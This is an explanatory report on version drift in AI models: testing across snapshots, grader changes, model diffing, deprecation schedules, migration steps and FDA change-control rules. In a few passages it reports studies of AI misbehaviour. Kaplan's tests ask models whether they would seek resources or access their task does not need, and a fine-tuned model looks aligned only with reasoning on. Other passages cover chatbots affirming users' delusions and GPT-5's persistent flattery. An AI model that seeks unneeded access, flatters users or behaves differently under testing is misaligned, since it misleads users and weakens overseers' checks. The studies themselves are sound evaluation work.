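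How often findings carry over from one model to the next depends on how much behavior changes between versions, and a paper's age doesn't measure that. Age is more useful for deciding which findings to check first. When a decision concerns a current model, an old study that says a model *cannot* do something deserves particular suspicion, because a single success by a newer model is enough to disprove a claim about AI in general.

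### Earlier publication and better labels

Posting preprints is the easiest way to shorten the delay. In Gabashvili's collection, the median preprint covered a model 218 days old, compared with 504.5 days for journal articles. But posting every manuscript on the day of submission would remove only the wait between submission and publication, typically about four and a half months.

The rest of the difference arises before papers reach a journal. Preprints used models about 109 days newer than manuscripts arriving at journals did, after adjustment for the year and how Gabashvili found the paper. Perhaps people who post preprints work faster or choose newer models. Posting a preprint wouldn't make a slow hospital team do either, and readers would get the results before peer reviewers had checked them for mistakes.

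Checklists can show readers how old the models in a study are. Gringras and Salahshoor propose one called VERSIO-AI, whose 13 items include the exact model, the test dates, the reasoning settings, the tools and the number of runs. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the level of capability it claims to represent (the frontier, for example, or a cheaper tier), or whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these three items would take about two sentences.

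Oddly, the test date isn't among the three. The separate specification for VERSIO-AI makes both the model version and the test date compulsory, and the authors haven't yet reconciled the two rules. The VERSIO-AI rule seems better, because missing dates are the reason their own median could be anywhere from 3.83 to 14.84 points, and a researcher can easily record the date.

Journals would also have to enforce the checklist. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting clinical trials of AI, has required the algorithm's version since 2020, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model specified a version or equivalent details. They concluded that the other half could not be traced to a particular model. However, they searched only titles and abstracts, so the missing details may be in the methods sections.

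Ko and colleagues checked 159 papers in leading medical journals, and their results, as reported by Gringras and Salahshoor, support this more optimistic reading. They found that 96.9% of the papers included the model version, but only 50.9% included the date of the test and 49.1% the exact prompt. Across the wider literature, Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that researchers are reporting test dates more often than they used to.

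### Replaceable models and repeated tests

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials should treat the model as a replaceable part. For example, a hospital could test whether doctors diagnose better with an AI assistant, while updating the assistant's model at planned intervals. The result would then describe a way of working that might outlast any one model. They also suggest naming the newest model when registering the trial and adapting afterwards.

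The drawback is that fewer patients are treated with each model. If a trial of 600 patients used three models in turn, about 200 would be treated with each. If complications rose from 5% to 8% with one model, there would be 16 cases instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaging the results for all three models could then hide that one was less safe. Such a trial seems better for deciding whether to use AI assistance at all than for approving a particular model. The team proposed the design but did not test it.

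Tests that a computer can mark are easier to keep current, because researchers can publish the questions and code and run them on each new model, but they can still require thousands of requests. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat a study of how well models fix faulty code. One part tested two models on 394 tasks with four kinds of feedback, which took more than 3,000 requests. Anthropic deprecated one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, during the work, so the researchers had to finish its runs before the deprecation deadline.

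Rerunning a test on new models can also mislead if the marker changes too. In the *CARE-MH* tests, newer GPT and Gemini models gave lower marks than older ones to the same answers. A team that replaced both the model under test and the model that marks it might see a decline in performance where there was none. It can avoid this by having the new marker also score some of the old answers.

That is possible only if someone has kept the old answers, because the models that wrote them may no longer be available. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeats a study of flaws in blockchain programs, partly because OpenAI planned to shut down all three GPT snapshots that produced the original results. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models it names no longer answered requests when checked on 17 August 2026.

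However, they had saved the raw outputs and used them to re-examine seven of their own claims and assumptions. Only one remained strongly supported. They found every problem without querying any model again.

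## Checking whether findings about one version hold for the next

*Version drift* is a change in a model's measured behaviour between snapshots or generations. The best-known example is from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which asked the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

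GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell by 33 points between its March and June snapshots, mainly because it stopped showing its reasoning. Both snapshots were prompted to think step by step. The March snapshot did, and its answers averaged 638 characters, while the June snapshot usually gave only its verdict. The June snapshot called almost 99% of the numbers composite (not prime), which was right about half the time because half of them were. Without the instruction to reason, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June snapshot 51.0%, a gap of about 9 points. The missing reasoning therefore accounted for about 24 of the 33 lost points, and a different prompt might have restored that reasoning.

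Chen and colleagues compared only two snapshots of GPT-4, and the later one did better on questions that require combining several facts, so they couldn't show that GPT-4 was getting worse in general. Their result also doesn't show that a fixed version can change, because the snapshots were separate versions and OpenAI offered both to programmers.

### How much does one version vary?

A 33-point fall is hard to mistake for chance, but most differences between versions are smaller. To find out whether one is real, a tester can:

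1. Pin a dated snapshot, and save the exact prompts, settings and answers, along with the model name that the provider returns with each answer.
2. Repeat the test on that snapshot, to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
3. Run the successor on the same questions, under the same conditions and with the same grader.
4. Compare the difference between the versions with the difference between the repeats.

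In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) asked two small open models whether they would take resources or access that their task didn't require. Across 40 combinations of training and settings, each model answered every question in two independent samples. The true difference between the samples was zero, but the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points. A tester who ran each version once and found a 3-point change would therefore have very little evidence that the versions differed.

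The repeats also show how small a change the test can detect. By the usual convention, the smallest change that a test will catch 80% of the time is

2.8 × the standard error of the difference

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (the threshold for significance at the 5% level) and 0.84 (the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it). Suppose a company has 200 test questions, and on 10% of them one version is right and the other wrong. The standard error is about √(0.10/200), or 2.2 percentage points, so the smallest change the company can reliably detect is 6.3 points. Halving that would take 800 questions. Rewording the existing questions helps less than it seems to, because a model tends to answer all the versions of a question in the same way. Kaplan used six wordings of each of his 30 questions but based his error margins on the 30.

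A finding of no change is incomplete unless the tester also reports how large a change the test could have missed. The smallest changes that Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could detect were 11 to 23 points, so a model could become noticeably more willing to help criminals without the test detecting it.

Some of the repeats should be weeks apart, because a model can also vary for reasons on the provider's side. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models whether to invest in a startup and how much, changing only the founder's gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the same test again five weeks later, and the results varied by different amounts across models, so each model needs its own baseline. GPT-4.1's premium for founders from elite universities hardly moved, from 0.37 standard deviations to 0.38. Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88, more than chance would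 explain, although the model's name had not changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had varied nearly as much between the two halves of the first run, so Facchini treats this as instability rather than drift.

"The same conditions" has to include the reasoning setting. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two were indistinguishable on the questions about resources and access. With reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the aligned answer less often, by 30 percentage points. A company that tested only with reasoning on could approve the model, then switch reasoning off to save money and get quite different behaviour. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately in small models, so we don't know whether developers'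 ordinary updates can have hidden effects like this.

### A reversal behind an unchanged name

The most dramatic recent change involved the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest". The benchmark SpiralBench tests how chatbots respond to a user who is drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories, with another AI model playing the user for 20 turns. It was run through this alias in August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) repeated 14 of the conversations through the same alias in early October.

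In August, harmful behaviour by the model, such as treating a delusion as true, was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. By October, helpful behaviour was more common. This comparison relies on GPT-5's grading of both months' conversations. Human graders marked only the October conversations and found about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour.

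Nobody repeated the conversations on the same day, so there is no proper baseline. But Kirgis and colleagues compared August and October results for GPT-4o's alias and found little difference, so a change in the simulated user or the grader is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

They conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught", since behaviour can change this much while the version remains the same. This goes too far, because OpenAI's documentation says the alias points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is currently using, so OpenAI most likely replaced one snapshot with another. The result is a strong argument against drawing lasting conclusions from tests of an alias, but it doesn't show that a pinned version's behaviour can reverse in two months. Researchers had little choice but to test the alias, because the fast version of GPT-5 had no dated snapshot to pin.

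The way testers reach a model also affects the result. Through the programming interface, harmful behaviour was 6.5 times as intense in GPT-4o as in GPT-5. On the ChatGPT website, which ordinary people use, it was 3.3 times as intense. A researcher who tested only through the programming interface would have been right that GPT-5 was better but would have overstated the improvement for people using the website.

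### When an audit expires

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and each audit counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini tested whether a result holds that long by running identical prompts on a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, with 5,400 calls per run. The table shows how four characteristics of the founder changed the amount invested, in standard deviations.

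| Characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name (compared with white American) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university (compared with US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The October column is the baseline. The elite-university premium changed by 0.10 in a year but only 0.01 in five weeks, so the yearly change looks real. The premium for women changed by about as much in five weeks as it had in a year, so its yearly change may be noise.

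Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any one effect, including the one for French names. Also, Facchini's software did not save the model name that OpenAI returned in 2025, so the saved program is the only evidence that the first run used GPT-4.1.

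OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter the output of an unchanged model. Such a change might explain the result, but no document shows that one affected GPT-4.1 during that year.

The audited model may also become unavailable. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and the hosting service had withdrawn a third. The fourth, GPT-4.1, shuts down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of this, although its policy is to give six months for generally available models.

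Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, rather than on a fixed date. This makes sense when one model replaces another, but it wouldn't have caught the change in GPT-4.1, because OpenAI didn't announce it. An employer would also need to repeat a small part of the audit on a schedule, and Facchini advises organisations to keep checking their models between audits.

### When the grader changes

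Replacing an AI grader can change the marks even when the work stays the same, as the *CARE-MH* tests showed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks averaged 56 points below the human marks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below.

A school that switched between the two versions in the middle of a year would see its students' marks fall sharply, even if their writing had not changed. The most common check, the correlation between the AI's marks and human marks, would not have revealed the problem, because it rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Correlation measures whether a grader gives higher marks to better essays, so it doesn't change if the grader takes 133 points off every essay.

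The other four version changes Sunkavalli tested moved the average by +45, −19, +125 and −71 points. All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and some raised scores while others lowered them, so a school can't assume that newer graders are harsher.

The school can detect a large shift with a small, fixed set of essays by having both versions mark them and averaging the differences. For a single essay, the difference between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points. With 20 essays, the standard error of the average is between 11 and 23 points, small enough to detect a shift of 133 but not one of 19. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and that the smallest shift required about 100.

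Correcting the average is nearly as easy. If both versions mark 100 essays that people have already marked, the school can adjust each version's marks to match the human average. In simulations, this correction removed the 133-point drop almost exactly on average, and was accurate to within 13 points in 95% of cases.

But the correction is valid only for the kind of essay used to calculate it. On Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, the newer Sonnet was slightly less severe overall than the older one. Its marks averaged 18.4% of the scale below the human marks, compared with 21.7% for the older model. Applying the Portuguese correction to English essays would have made a school's marks less consistent.

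A correction also can't repair a changed ranking. Suppose the old version gives three essays 700, 650 and 600. If the new version gives them 567, 517 and 467, adding 133 to each restores the old marks. If it gives them 517, 567 and 467, the average has fallen by the same 133 points, but adding 133 to each leaves the first two essays in the wrong order. Any other formula that keeps higher marks above lower ones has the same problem.

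In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced three open models that were scoring research proposals and found both problems, as well as a worse one.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score (standard deviations) | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 0.45 more lenient |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
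| Part of that change beyond same-version noise | 12 points | 35 points | 14 points |
| Main problem | Shifted average | Changed ranking | Almost no ranking left |
| Zhang and Yang's remedy | Correct the scores | Score everything again | Don't use the new version |

About two thirds of the change in Qwen's selection would have happened if the same version had scored the proposals twice, while nearly all of Gemma's came from the new version. Without the third row, the two updates would look equally disruptive. Gemma's average score hardly moved because the new version was much stricter on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, and these changes partly cancelled out. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one. This didn't happen when it scored code reviews.

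The three categories are less distinct than the table suggests. Qwen's ranking also changed more than it did in repeat tests, so under Zhang and Yang's rule it should probably be rescored too. A correction fitted to all of Qwen's scores fixed the average but accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved.

One suggested method is to test a new grader on a few dozen proposals of known quality, using about 200 calls in total. The test checks first whether the scores bunch together, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does on a repeat run, and finally whether only the average has moved. In a trial on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with thresholds fixed in advance, the small test correctly showed that GPT-5.5 was stricter, but it estimated the shift at 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 on a larger set. The two versions disagreed on whether a proposal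 met the cut-off in 33% of cases. Correcting the scores reduced this to 19%, which is still too high if individual decisions matter.

### Searching for changes nobody thought to test

All of these tests require someone to decide in advance what to measure, whereas *model diffing* is a way to find differences that nobody was looking for. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software then grouped similar differences, and a language model summed up each group in a sentence such as "the new version uses more tables". Another model checked each sentence against answers to 500 new prompts, recording how often the behaviour appeared and whether it appeared in the predicted version.

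Kempf and colleagues tried this on the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. They found changes in style that Google had not documented. The stable version was more conversational, while the preview used more headings, tables and mathematical notation. They confirmed two of these by searching the answers directly. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and LaTeX formulas rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. An accuracy test could easily miss these changes, even though the extra tables would be an obvious problem for a company whose website can't display them.

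They also tried a second method that uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Both models' answers go through a third model fitted with this tool, so the method works even when the weights of the first two are secret. It found much the same changes, but its descriptions were more literal, listing more vertical bars and hyphens where the first method listed tables.

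Diffing can find fairly rare behaviour. When Kempf and colleagues compared an ordinary Qwen model with one trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, although the first method's description of it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. But neither method detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those.

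A company would therefore do better to use prompts from its own work than a general collection. It could also run the software on two sets of answers from the same version to see how many false differences the software reports.

### What carried over

Broad tendencies carried over best. In Facchini's tests, founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, across models from five companies and both old and new generations. With six different business pitches, they received more in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. Facchini attributes this to the models learning from similar records of past investment, in which investors usually rewarded such founders. If so, a new model will probably have the same preference. Flattery also persisted across generations. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, consistent with users' complaints that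 it was colder, but it still flattered the user nearly once per turn.

The size and form of a tendency were less stable. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities only 7 percentage points more often than other founders, but gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts, based on the first model's results, would have missed most of the bias in the second.

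Exact scores carried over worst from one model generation to the next. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of each of four open model lines on truthfulness, fairness and safety, using 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Scores changed by an average of 8.00 points between generations, compared with 2.22 points in a simulation where the models' true scores stayed the same. The newer model scored lower in 19 of 40 comparisons. The table shows the truthfulness scores.

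| Model line | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 41.8% | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen | 42.5% | 51.3% | 24.7% |
| Mistral | 50.8% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma | 44.8% | 35.2% | 29.7% |

A buyer who expected each line of models to keep its first score would have been right about Mistral but badly wrong about Qwen and Gemma. The exact figures deserve some caution because Fan and colleagues simulated the noise instead of repeating the tests, so their baseline could be too high or too low. They also limited answers to 64 tokens, which may have penalised models that explain themselves before answering. They tested only small models and don't claim that the results apply to larger models or to closed ones such as GPT and Claude.

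Evidence that a model is suitable for a particular job can also fail to hold for a newer version that scores higher on a better-known measure of ability. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to answer another as that person. They then checked whether the relationships between the two sets of answers matched those in a panel of 2,058 people. Llama 3.1 reproduced the overall pattern fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. But among the three Llama releases they compared, the newest, Llama 3.3, did worst on two of the three main measures. A research team that validated an earlier release and then upgraded could have got less realistic simulated respondents.

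## Moving an organisation's systems to a new model

When a new model comes out, an organisation whose software runs on an older one can ignore it, test it or switch to it. Ignoring a release takes no work at first, but the organisation can do so only until the old model is retired.

### How long a model stays available

OpenAI promises programmers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. ChatGPT follows a separate timetable, and its users lost GPT-4o long before programmers will. Anthropic, in *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days' notice and often gives little more. For example, it announced on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. It publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. Anthropic says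 it retires models to free up capacity for new ones.

Many organisations rent models through a cloud company, which may set its own retirement dates. Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best option. Amazon Web Services (AWS) used to keep every model on its Bedrock service for at least 12 months, according to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Models launched since 7 September 2026 instead each have an earliest retirement date and a notice period of either six months or 45 days, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Google has recently given the least notice of the three.

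| Provider | Notice before shutdown | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | They fail |
| Google | From none to four weeks in several cases since October 2026 | Google sends them to another model |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch; reminder at least 60 days before | They fail or go to a newer model, depending on the customer's contract and settings |
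| AWS | 6 months, or 45 days for some models | They fail |

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price due to last until the end of December. On 8 October, 56 days later, it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September, Google had told users of its 2.5 models that these were not deprecated and would run "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements, shows that the notice came on 2 November. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

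Rerouting turns the name of a particular model into an alias. The program may keep running, but on a model its owner may never have tested. It may still break, because Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't support some settings that 2.5 Pro accepted. When a request fails, the owner at least knows that something has changed.

### Which releases are worth testing

An organisation can rule out many releases by comparing the cost of moving with the savings. Suppose a company spends $2,000 a month on a model, and a new one would do the same work for 30% less. If the move takes 80 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it costs $8,000 and saves $600 a month, so the company needs more than 13 months to recover the cost and may have to move again before then. A company that spends $50,000 a month would recover the same cost in about 16 days.

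A new model is also worth testing if the current one fails at something important or will soon be retired. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that retirements have forced a migration roughly every 12 months. According to *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first migration and a couple of weeks once it had a procedure. A company's first migration could take all of the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives, so the company should start before the notice arrives.

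### Steps in a migration

Published advice on migrations agrees on most of the following steps.

1. List every application that uses a model, with the exact version, its retirement date, the person responsible and a fallback.
2. Collect test cases from the organisation's real work, including awkward requests and rare ones where a mistake would be serious.
3. Run the old and new models on the same cases, several times each.
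4. Read the cases that got worse, adjust the prompts and run the tests again.
5. Send a small share of live requests to the new model, and watch for errors, delays and higher costs.
6. Move the rest in stages, and keep the old model ready until the new one has proved reliable.

The second step is easier for a replacement than for a new product because, as Casey and colleagues point out, the old model's performance shows what quality is acceptable. The organisation should keep the cases in its own files. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its own evaluation dashboard for 30 November 2026, eleven days before it retires GPT-5. A customer who had not acted on six months of warnings could therefore lose the testing tool just before needing it.

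A single user request may also involve several model calls. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives an example with a safety check, a classifier that works out what the user wants, a step that rewrites the query, the answer and a formatting step, each with its own prompt to recheck. If each of the five steps succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds 90% of the time. If a new model lowers each step to 97%, the chain falls to 86%, so a decline that looks harmless when each step is tested separately lowers the overall success rate by more than four points.

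Live traffic can reveal problems that stored test cases miss. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026) describes Microsoft's worked example of a fictional retailer with a shopping assistant. The new model passed its offline tests but slowed down product pages in a trial on live traffic. The retailer went back to GPT-4o mini for those pages and kept the new model for summaries prepared in advance. This arrangement is sensible, since an organisation doesn't have to move all its work at once.

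### When a better average hides a serious decline

Suppose an energy supplier uses a model to sort 10,000 customer emails a month. Most are about bills, but 2% report a suspected gas leak and must reach an engineer immediately. The supplier tests its current model and the new one on 500 old emails, chosen to include far more reports of gas leaks than a random sample would.

| Kind of email | Share of real emails | Test cases | Old model correct | New model correct |
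|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 70% | 200 | 170 (85%) | 182 (91%) |
| Moving home | 28% | 200 | 180 (90%) | 186 (93%) |
| Suspected gas leak | 2% | 100 | 95 (95%) | 85 (85%) |

To get the overall accuracy, the supplier weights each row by its share of real emails:

- Old model: 0.70 × 85 + 0.28 × 90 + 0.02 × 95 = 86.6%
- New model: 0.70 × 91 + 0.28 × 93 + 0.02 × 85 = 91.4%

The new model would make 484 fewer mistakes a month, but the number of misdirected reports of gas leaks would rise from about 10 to about 30. A random sample of 500 emails would probably not have revealed this rise, because it would have contained only about ten reports of gas leaks, and the new model would have misdirected about one more of them than the old one.

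The supplier should also compare the two models' answers email by email. Suppose the new model got 12 gas-leak emails wrong that the old one had got right, and corrected two of the old model's mistakes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls each of the 12 new errors a *negative flip*. Reading those 12 emails might show that they all mention a smell without using the word "gas", in which case a better prompt could fix the errors. Testing only the emails likely to flip would save time, but, as the paper's title indicates, no single signal predicts them across all updates.

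If no prompt works, the supplier can send emails about suspected gas leaks to the old model and all other emails to the new one, provided that something reliable, such as a keyword filter, sorts them first. This would be 91.6% accurate overall, slightly better than the new model alone, but it would work only until the old model was retired. By then the supplier would need another model, or a person, to read the emails about suspected leaks.

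Real updates produce the same mixture of gains and losses. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. When they randomly shuffled the answers between models, the method produced essentially no false changes.

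GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on a test of following instructions. It was reliably better on 11.3% of the prompts and reliably worse on 8.3%. Xu and Wu found both kinds of change in all nine of their comparisons, including those where the average fell. They used public benchmarks, so a company can't assume that the same percentages apply to its own work.

Some of these losses are easy to repair. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score on the instruction test fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking allowed small differences in format. Sol was therefore about as good as GPT-5.5 for a person reading the answers, but worse for a program that expects an exact format. A clearer prompt or a more tolerant program might recover most of that loss.

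### How late organisations move

Official surveys show how many businesses use AI, but not how current their models are. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20.0% of enterprises with at least ten workers used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. An enterprise counts as a user whether its model is a month old or three years old. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey, which asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, has the same limitation.

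In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub, where programmers share software, for changes that moved an application off a retired model. After correcting for mistakes in the automated search, Kim estimates that programmers made 82% of these changes after the model's shutdown date. The median change came 39 days late.

Two people checked a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to working products, so about a third of all the moves, rather than 82%, were clearly emergency repairs. Most of the other late changes were planned changes that mentioned no failure, or tidying of old lists of models. The search also excluded any change made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement. Teams that upgraded as soon as a successor came out would often not appear in the data, so the sample probably makes programmers look later than they are. On the other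 hand, the sample also omits abandoned projects that never moved.

The code changes were too small to explain the delay. The median change added 14 lines and deleted six. Programmers had written the model's name directly into the source code in 94% of cases, but most applications needed edits to only one or two files. Applications that already used software that makes it easy to swap models moved late about as often as those without it (70% compared with 72%). Experience didn't seem to help either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the changes were late both the first time and afterwards.

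The data suggest that longer notice might help, but they can't show how much difference it would make by itself. For several Claude models with 60 to 76 days' notice, between 79% and 97% of the changes came late. For OpenAI's Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants that had a year's notice, about 14% did. But programmers had to rewrite their software to leave the Assistants API, which may have made them plan ahead. With six months' notice, results varied widely, from 59% late for one GPT-4 preview to 97% for another.

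A lack of testing is another likely cause. Only 4.5% of the messages that programmers wrote with their changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, and most teams have no evaluation suite, according to The AI Wire's summary of Microsoft's guidance. Replacing the model's name takes minutes, but a team with no test cases has to create them before it can judge the new model. Some teams also didn't notice the failure. In 8% of the genuine moves that the two people checked, the software had hidden the error. For example, one application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

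### What the 84% figure measures

The investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that organisations make little use of frontier models. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), he reports that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, don't go to "state of the art" models.

According to the footnotes, Tunguz took the most-used named models on OpenRouter in each of 30 weeks, from November 2025 to May 2026, and looked up their scores on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. A model counted as near the state of the art if its score was within 10% of that week's best. These models handled about 17.5% of the tokens in the first 13 weeks and 14.6% in the last 13.

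The 84% would include even a cheap model released that week if it scored too low, so Tunguz's result is compatible with Vercel's finding that its customers mostly use recent models. As Tunguz acknowledges, the figure also leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they may well use frontier models more. In data from the payments company Ramp, which Tunguz also cites, GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens.

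Counting tokens also gives most weight to large, cheap jobs. In August 2026, the six models that handled 80% of the volume cost about $0.50 per million tokens on average, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. If 84% of tokens cost $0.50 per million and the other 16% cost $20, the 16% would account for 88% of the spending. Organisations could therefore be spending most of their money on frontier models even if they send most of their text to cheaper ones.

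### Is staying on an older model a mistake?

Price is a good reason to avoid frontier models for routine work that cheaper models do well. By Tunguz's calculation, the six popular models deliver about 77% of the best score for 2.5% of Fable 5's price, so paying 40 times as much for such work would be wasteful. But price is often a poor reason to keep an old model. GPT-4o, for example, costs far more than GPT-6 Luna, its recommended replacement. An old model's price can also rise in its last months. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* reports that from December 2025, Bedrock charged $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for extended access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, twice the model's original price.

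Stability is a better reason to stay with the current model. Each migration brings some new errors, so an organisation that skips a release avoids one round of them. Xu and Wu's findings give this some support. Results changed reliably on 23% of difficult mathematics questions between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and on 24% between GPT-5.5 and Sol. But they changed on only 15% between GPT-5.4 and Sol, because some of the changes cancelled out. A company that went straight to Sol would therefore have faced fewer changes than one that took both steps. On the other two benchmarks, the direct move changed results on more questions than either single step, but on fewer than the two steps combined.

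Organisations that stay on an older model risk missing useful changes because they often stop paying attention to new releases. A team that skips releases for a year may not learn that a newer model could do work it still does by hand, or that the developer has fixed a flaw in its current model. When the developer announces that model's retirement, the team may have only 60 days to build a test set and learn how the replacement behaves.

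Staying on an older model is therefore sound for an organisation that knows the model's retirement date, has a test set ready and occasionally runs a new model through it. Kim's data suggest that many programmers who stay have not deliberately chosen to. An outsider can't tell from the model's age whether an organisation chose to stay, but can ask to see its latest test results.

### Rules written for a fixed product

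Regulators have traditionally approved a product assuming it will stay the same. In the United States, a medical device maker usually needs a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves every few months, this would mean either frequent reviews or an outdated product.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a device's maker sets out the changes it intends to make. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the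 protocol.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as the new version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans and at least 87% for each make of scanner. If a version fails, hospitals keep the old one. The minimum for each make of scanner prevents the problem in the gas-leak example, where a better average hid a decline in one important group.

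The approach suits a company that controls its own model much better than one that rents a model from OpenAI or Google. A company that rents can't describe how the next model will differ before the developer has built it. It also can't promise to keep the old version if the new one fails, because the developer may switch the old version off. A plan could instead specify the tests that any replacement must pass, but if every available replacement failed, the company would have to withdraw the product. A device maker in this position has a strong reason to use an open model it can run itself, even if a rented one scores higher.

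Organisations' own rules have similar problems. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, recommends upgrading high-risk applications by hand, letting important ones upgrade when their model expires, and moving low-risk ones whenever Microsoft changes the default. The rule for important applications seems too relaxed, because unless somebody has tested the replacement first, the application will start using an unfamiliar model on a date Microsoft chose.

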